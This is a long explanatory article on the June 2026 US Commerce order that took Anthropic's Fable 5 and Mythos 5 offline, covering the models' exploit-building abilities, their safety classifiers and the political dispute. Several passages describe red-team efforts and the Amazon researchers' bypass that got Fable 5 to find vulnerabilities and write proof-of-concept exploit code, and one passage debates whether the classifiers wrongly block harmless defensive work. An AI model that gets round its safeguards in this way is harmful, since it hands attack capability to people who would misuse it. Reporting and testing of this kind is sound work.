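# The June 2026 US order that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline

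## The two models, the company and the government before June 11

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

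Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to a foreign country or a foreign person. The Commerce Department runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses. The rules also apply inside the United States. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the government treats giving a model to a foreign national on American soil as equivalent to exporting it. The government had never before limited the release of a leading AI model, and lawyers dispute whether export law allows it to.

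Headlines about "Mythos" that month covered two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Nolan (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5, which anyone could use, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of vetted organisations. Both run on the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Anthropic had already announced an older Mythos in April, which made the names more confusing.

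### What Mythos-class models can do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to crash the software, steal from it or take it over. AI models had been getting good at finding vulnerabilities for a while, but they were poor at building exploits until the April model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

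The same team also tested the model on real software. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. A second copy of the model checked whether each reported bug was real and important enough to pursue. One such search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. That search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

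Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they are describing their own company's product, but outside evidence is consistent with their account. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

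Anthropic says it never trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so whatever makes a model better at patching software also makes it better at attacking it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic held it back from general release.

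Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive work. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was to let the people who maintain critical software find and fix its flaws before other developers' models, or attackers, caught up. The programme began on April 7 with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

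By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing them was much slower. Of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Some people in the US government later objected to some of the foreign organisations.

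### One model, two releases

In the May update, Anthropic also admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like this, and said that was why it wasn't available to the public. On June 2, Anthropic still said that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. One week later, it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough for general use.

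In its June 9 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic attributed this quick turnaround to several months of improvement. It later added that it had doubled the number of staff on the problem in the month before launch. The June 2 wording was quite possibly out of date by the time it appeared, but officials who had read it had some reason to wonder what had changed.

The most important safeguards here are safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on pre-release testing that accompanied the launch, describes two stages for cybersecurity. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a blocked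 request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic deliberately made them broad, accepting that they would block some harmless requests, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. Glasswing partners could upgrade to it from Mythos Preview on launch day, and Anthropic planned to widen access in consultation with the US government.

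The System Card gives scores for Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, which indicate how much the classifiers have to hold back. A blocked Fable 5 request goes to Opus 4.8, so the last column below also shows roughly the performance a Fable 5 user should get on such tasks.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 147: attempts that end in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
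| ExploitBench: average steps towards a full exploit, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a more serious memory flaw | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

The gap is enormous for finished exploits but small for reproducing known flaws, where a model already on public sale was close behind. A safeguard failure that exposes exploit-building is therefore much more serious than one that exposes bug-finding, and much of the later argument was about that difference. The UK institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside. The test networks had no live defenders, so the results are less informative about well-guarded companies.

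### What the pre-release tests found

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Anthropic reported in the launch post that outside testers, who were offered rewards through a bug bounty for breaking the safeguards, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

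Anthropic's System Card lists limits that make the thousand-hour figure less impressive than it sounds. The figure was estimated from about 100,000 attempts in a public contest against Opus 4.8, fitted with defences similar to Fable 5's. A private contest on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers could do both.

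Other testers got further:

- The UK institute's team needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a whole one, and they were still working on it at launch.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, found a method that got Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. Adapting it to the launch version took five days.
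- Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5. On Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards it completed 57%, and on Opus 4.7 it completed 73%.

These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was much harder to break than its earlier models. They don't show that it was unbreakable, and Anthropic didn't claim it was. The launch post calls it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks" and sets a lower goal of making them slow and costly enough that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. In the System Card, Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

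Anyone who read those documents on June 9 should have expected someone to report a bypass within days. Anthropic acknowledged at the end of the month that neither the industry nor the government had an agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be to warrant action.

### The Pentagon dispute and the thaw

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. In October 2025, David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of using fear to win regulation in its own favour. Relations broke down in February 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War.

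The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. He argued that AI systems weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons without proper guardrails, and said the department had threatened to name the company a "supply chain risk", a label that no American company had ever received.

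Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's models, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation, which barred the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work. In a March statement from Anthropic, Amodei repeated that the company did not want to be involved in operational military decisions, and apologised for a leaked internal post he had written within hours of the announcements.

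On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief, the Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes. The results were split:

- **California.** On March 26 Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the two designations along with the president's wider ban. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a law firm's guide for contractors, points out that her ruling didn't touch the other designation.
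- **Washington, DC.** On April 8 a federal appeals court declined to pause that other designation, while accepting that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. At the hearing in May the judges sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

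So when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic was still, for some purposes, an official risk to the US military's supply chain. (In August Judge Lin ruled the designation before her unlawful, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. A senior Pentagon official replied that the label still stood, in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.)

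But relations had warmed. Herrera and Nolan date the change to April, when Anthropic coordinated the Mythos Preview release with US national security agencies. Anthropic announced Glasswing one day before the appeals court's refusal, so the lawsuits and the cooperation overlapped. Anthropic says it then spent weeks working with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies on the approach that became the June 2 executive order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that by mid-June the Financial Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos for its own cyberattacks. The government evidently valued the model, but it didn't necessarily trust the company, and the model's value may even have made letting others use it riskier.

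### The June 2 executive order

In late May, the White House seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft of the executive order and had invited top AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed version made two notable changes. It cut the maximum time the government could have with a new model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

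*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, calls for the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers, both within 60 days. The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

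As worded, the 30 days run up to the release to the first outside partners, though many summaries, including the Center for AI Safety's, describe them as running up to general release. The difference matters for a company like Anthropic because, in a Glasswing-style release, partners could get access months before the public. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, so on June 9 Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow or skip.

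Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models. The two are compatible, at least on paper, because Section 3(c) doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already hold. Section 5(a) preserves each department's existing legal authority, and Commerce's power to license exports comes from an act of Congress.

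## How the order was decided on June 11 and 12

Officials had considered using that power against Anthropic before anyone reported a flaw in Fable 5. The dispute began over an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the organisations Anthropic had given it to.

Nearly all the detail comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic or Amazon, who had reasons to promote their own versions. Nguyen (2026), in *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable*, writes that factions around President Trump have long leaked competing stories to hurt rivals or protect themselves, and describes several conflicting versions that came out within days of this order. The main timings are fairly reliable, but the accounts of who said what on the phone are much less so.

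### The quarrel over the Glasswing list

Several weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would join Project Glasswing. The administration approved the list. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan take these figures from The Washington Post. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds, from the same story, that the extra 50 already had access when officials heard about them. The two groups total about 160 organisations, close to the roughly 150 Anthropic announced on June 2, so this was probably the same expansion.

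Part of the trouble was that Anthropic did not identify the new recipients for days, and senior officials began to consider export controls to "claw back the technology", according to a passage of the Post story quoted by Reece (2026). When Anthropic named them, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. WIRED's sources identified it as SK Telecom, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China.

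The White House told Axios, in *They screwed us*, that it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that an entity with "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party" had Mythos. Both sides agree that Anthropic revoked the entity's access, but a source close to Anthropic said in the same article that it did so without any such threat. According to the Post, officials were considering controls before they had the names, so it is unclear when, or whether, anyone at Anthropic heard the threat.

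The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo suggested from this that the order may already have been prepared, with Amazon's finding as the final trigger. It also noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. That ownership is a reason for some extra care with a story that shifts attention from Amazon's phone call to Anthropic's customer list. But WIRED and Axios had their own sources for the telecom dispute, and the Post's account is probably right in outline.

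### Thursday, June 11: Amazon's warning

In the days after the June 9 launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get past its safeguards and obtain information that they thought an attacker could use. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in the company and supplies much of its computing.

Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the warning reached the government almost by accident. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the bypass that Thursday during a pre-scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested taking it straight to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jassy spoke to him the same day. Jassy described the bypass but also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all leading AI models, including those of other companies.

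*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, also describes Jassy's concern as general, but dates his conversation with officials to Friday. He may well have spoken to them on both days. If his main point was the general concern, the government's response didn't reflect it, because it acted against only one company.

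It's also unclear who approached whom. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source in Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This is consistent with a government request but doesn't confirm one.

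Bessent was an odd person to receive a report about an AI model's safeguards, since the Treasury doesn't oversee AI testing, but he had worried for months about what Mythos-powered attacks could do to the financial system. He had also helped to bring Anthropic back into favour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 17 that he had joined a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, which looked like the start of better relations. A source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth at the Pentagon.

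At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. None of the reports names them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in their tests. Six separate discoveries would be strong evidence of a serious weakness, but the calls would add almost nothing if the other five companies' executives were repeating what they had heard from Amazon. Anthropic believed on Friday that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

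### Friday, June 12: the calls, the deadline and the letter

One official told Axios that officials spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday to get the model withdrawn. Sources on the company's side put the start later. They describe a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time in which the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that this demand came in the initial call.

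If Anthropic's sources are right, there were no hours of persuasion before the ultimatum. They could have come afterwards, because the letter arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call. The official who spoke to Axios may have had the order of events wrong, or the earlier conversations may have involved people Anthropic's sources didn't count.

Amodei, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part in a series of tense calls that day, according to a Politico report that Bracy summarises in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and didn't open up the model's abilities in general. The officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough. Bessent told Amodei directly that this was a bad decision, according to Nolan's summary of the same report.

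The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m., with both models still online. Lutnick then called Amodei to say that the problem needed a quick solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. The official gave no time for the call, so it may have come earlier. Anthropic's source says that Amodei and colleagues kept arguing after they heard about the controls, saying that the bypass was simple and didn't show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things.

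The letter came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Amodei realised that the company would have to take the models offline altogether, and called Lutnick back that evening. Lutnick replied that this "was indeed the goal", in Axios' paraphrase of the official. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

That reply, if the official reported it accurately, shows that Lutnick understood the order would shut the models down worldwide, and that export law was the available means of getting them off the market. Anthropic's statement presents the worldwide shutdown as the "net effect" of an order about foreign nationals, and many people wondered that weekend whether the government had understood what it was asking for.

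### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter. The US official told Axios that Lutnick acted "at the direction of President Trump". Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction and put Lutnick in charge of the matter.

It's harder to say who recommended the order. Bessent brought in the warning, Cairncross joined the calls, and the NSA had already wanted controls. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that national security and cybersecurity experts inside the government had grown alarmed. But the head of Commerce's export control office later told Congress that there was no formal interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

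It is also unclear how much anyone checked before acting. The US official said the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention, but did not say when. Roughly a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which is enough time to reproduce a simple bypass but very little to find out whether other companies' models would do the same thing without a bypass.

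Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, and that the Anthropic dispute deepened the clash. Sources said Commerce Secretary Lutnick had been out of favour for going off message in television interviews, but his standing improved after the letter, when a senior official told Axios that he was "fixing a problem" and "not being a problem".

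### Where the two accounts conflict

David Sacks made the fullest public statement of the administration's case on Saturday, June 13. He had left his job as AI and crypto czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. In a post on X, which thezvi reproduces in full, he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration then acted "reluctantly". He presented this account as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, and didn't claim to have been on the calls.

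| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the government approve the launch? | It tried to get Anthropic to pause, and the company failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order. | The government gave explicit approval, or at least knew the date and didn't object. |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw? | Yes. Amodei turned down a request to fix it or withdraw the model. | No. The company never refused to fix anything. |
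| Did officials say what the threat was? | They spent hours asking the company to work with them. | The 1 p.m. call and the letter gave no specifics. |
| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes. |

Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable, while a source close to the company made the weaker claim that it had notified the government several times about June 9 and that nobody objected. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch. That account is plausible because Anthropic had a testing partnership with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

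The administration's claim is ambiguous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the letter on June 12, quotes an official as saying that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause "releasing" the models. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, takes this to mean a request to delay the launch. It could equally mean Friday's request to take down a model that was already out. That is how thezvi reads it, and that reading fits better with the rest of the record.

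According to several Fox Business sources, officials had told Anthropic that they would treat the Fable 5 launch as the first trial of the June 2 order. But the order's voluntary procedure was still unwritten, so there was no formal approval step on June 9. A testing team at CAISI could have told Anthropic that it had no objection, and Anthropic could have taken that as approval, without anyone in Lutnick's or Bessent's office agreeing to anything. That seems the most likely explanation, though neither side has published the messages that would show whether it is right.

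**Refusal.** The two sides may be describing the same conversation. In Sacks' version, Anthropic was asked to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and only withdrawal was possible in 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this type of issue would take weeks of research, with no guarantee against new ones. The model was still running when the letter arrived, so Anthropic had not withdrawn it when asked. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". In its statement that night, Anthropic called the findings minor and stood by its safeguards, which makes the substance of the source's account easy to believe.

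So Anthropic turned down the demand it could have met and disputed the need for the other one. Whether that amounts to refusing to fix the flaw depends on exactly what the officials asked for, and none of the accounts gives the wording of the request. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, pointed out that blocking one known technique might take a weekend, but no AI company could promise that nobody would ever find another.

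Anthropic's complaint about the nature of the threat is somewhat overstated, because the company knew what the dispute was about. Amazon had already told it about the bypass, Amodei argued on Friday's calls about how narrow the bypass was, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic says it lacked an explanation of why this bypass threatened national security, and that it had nothing from the government in writing, "only" verbal evidence.

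Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That reason doesn't explain what had happened to make the risk urgent that Friday, or what the company would need to fix.

The accounts of the retreat conflict, and there is no way to tell which is wrong. The allegation matters only because it shows how officials felt about the company by that afternoon.

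### Why the administration did it

Sacks' security argument is serious, and people who believed it had good reason to move fast. Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, anyone could have the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release. An official told Axios on June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

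The administration left other companies alone for the same reason. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first. This rule is coherent, because a hole in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is stronger. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's objection that the hole had exposed only abilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered to everyone without a bypass.

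The order also covered Mythos 5, which an emergency over Fable 5 did not require. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity classifiers to bypass, so Amazon's finding did not change what the model's vetted users could do. Officials may have included Mythos 5 simply because the two share an underlying model. But the earlier dispute had left the government worried about foreign members of Glasswing, which gave it a separate reason to want Mythos 5 under licence.

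Suspicion of China probably played some part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan, summarizing Semafor's reporting, writes that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, which would be far more alarming. Neither article offers evidence that this happened, and Gizmodo's article suggests that the group was the Korean telecom company. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks over the jailbreak. Leaving out its most persuasive fact would be strange, so the suspicion was either weak or too secret to share.

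Most officials who talked to reporters gave a different reason, saying they had stopped trusting Anthropic. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance and now regretted it: "They screwed us." A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

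Uren is also critical of the government's process, but he agrees that Anthropic mishandled the situation. He argues that data and expert testimony don't sway this administration, and that when officials ask a company to reassess its guardrails, it should just say yes.

This explanation suits the officials because it puts the blame on Anthropic, but it also makes the situation look less like an emergency. Another source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the answer might be an attitude fix that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", which nobody would suggest for a cyberweapon loose on the internet. Still, distrust explains much that the security argument doesn't, including why the order covered Mythos 5 and why the deadline was so short. Because of the Glasswing dispute, officials had come to expect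 Anthropic to act first and tell them later, and on Friday the company told them that their newest worry wasn't real.

The remaining suspicion is that the order was a continuation of Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. Sacks called attempts to connect the two "wrong", and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon matter was completely unrelated. Hegseth, the secretary of war, undercut both denials when he recalled on X that the department had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever" and added, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move."

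Two senators linked the order to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Angus King, a Maine independent, told CyberScoop in *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* that he was sceptical because of the administration's "otherwise announced antipathy to this company". Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had also pointed to the quarrel in a statement. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* notes that a federal judge had already wondered whether the government's stated reasons in the Pentagon case were a pretext. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that if Anthropic's version of the facts is right, the order looks like an overreaction at best and part of a vindictive campaign at worst.

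But the evidence for revenge is thin. Hegseth's post came after the order, and none of the accounts puts him on the Friday calls. Bessent, who was on them, had worked to repair relations, and the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the Financial Times. By August even Sen. Mark Warner had softened. In a letter published in his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), he and four other Democratic senators told the administration that it "may have been responding to real security concerns" and complained mainly about an opaque, improvised process.

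The feud may still have influenced the order, even if nobody planned revenge. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said at first that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. A few days later, in a passage Nguyen quotes, Ball called Anthropic "a political enemy of this Administration", partly by its own choice, and said it was naive for a company in that position to release a model without great caution. On that view, officials would have given another company the benefit of the doubt over the same report. That is plausible but hard to test, because no other company had a model the administration put in the same class.

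In September, Axios' Mike Allen asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick about trusting Amodei. Lutnick replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

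## The reported safeguard bypass and how dangerous it was

Whether the order was a reasonable response depends mostly on what Amazon's researchers had found. Amazon hasn't published their report. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesman, who would not confirm that the company had tested Fable 5. Public information about the findings comes mainly from Anthropic, unnamed officials and one expert to whom Anthropic showed the report.

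### The administration's case

The administration could base most of its case on Anthropic's own statements. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recalls that the company had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Two months after Anthropic said this, only safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of a stronger model. Amazon, which both sides trusted, then reported that its researchers had got past those safeguards. Amazon had billions invested in Anthropic, which gave it good financial reasons to play down the finding rather than exaggerate it, as a rival might have.

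Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Officials may also have known more than the public about the capabilities the safeguards restricted. According to Tom's Hardware, The Economist reported that Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had told Senator Warner that Mythos broke into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems within hours during a controlled test. That account is third-hand, and it's unclear what access the model had at the start. Because it concerns Mythos itself, it suggests how bad a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards could be, but doesn't show that Amazon had found one. Warner still criticised the order.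 He told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent, risk-based process.

There is also a fair argument for acting quickly. If a bypass opens up a model's most dangerous abilities, spending two weeks on careful study gives attackers that long to use them. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get through within days, foreign adversaries could too. But that is true of any bypass, even a harmless one, so the argument for speed only works if this one gave access to something dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that officials insisted to Anthropic that it did. According to Wong (2026), in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, a White House spokesperson called it "very serious"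 but said the details were secret.

### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached "portions" of Mythos. Every Fable 5 user already talks to the same underlying model, so this would not mean that the researchers had broken into a second, hidden one. How dangerous the bypass was depends on which of the model's abilities it lets the user reach.

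Amazon's concerns centred on the demonstration code, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security professionals write such code, called a proof of concept, to check that a flaw is real or that a patch has closed it, but an attacker can use it as a starting point. Anthropic's first description of the finding, on June 12, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that the technique had identified, and left out the exploit demonstration that apparently worried Amazon most. The company included the demonstration in its June 30 account.

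### The one outside reader

Katie Moussouris founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

She said the researchers tested open-source code with flaws already listed in public catalogues, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. She told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. She also said that turning the model's output into test scripts took several stages of manual work, and that those scripts could then become proof-of-concept code.

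Known and planted flaws are sensible for a quick test because the researchers can check the answers, but they show much less about how dangerous a model is. A model may have read about a catalogued flaw during training, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that experts have missed for 27 years. Anthropic originally worried that Mythos could find flaws nobody knew about and build working attacks on them. Moussouris's description doesn't indicate that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do that, or that they tried.

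In an X post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), she concluded that the finding was not a jailbreak. Defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and in her view Fable 5 had simply done that job. Her conclusion goes a bit far, since she herself told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to bypass the guardrails, and Anthropic later called the result a bypass. Her argument is better understood as a claim that Fable 5 shouldn't have blocked this kind of work.

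That claim is reasonable, but Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same technique to look for weaknesses in someone else's code. Kahn also noted that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into an attack on its own.

Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic did train a classifier that blocks the technique, but admitted that it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

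Anthropic chose her, which raises the question of how far to trust her reading. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She has also worked with the government. She helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But her opinion of export controls was easy to predict. She had spent years on a US expert group renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, after a 2013 rule on "intrusion software" accidentally covered ordinary defensive work.

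A source told Axios that the administration objected to her because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", and that praise from Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether the flaws in the report were old or new. Still, Anthropic's case would have been much stronger if it had also shown the report to an expert the government trusted, or to several people who might have disagreed with each other. Nobody independent has checked her factual account, though it closely matches Anthropic's.

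### Whether weaker models could do the same

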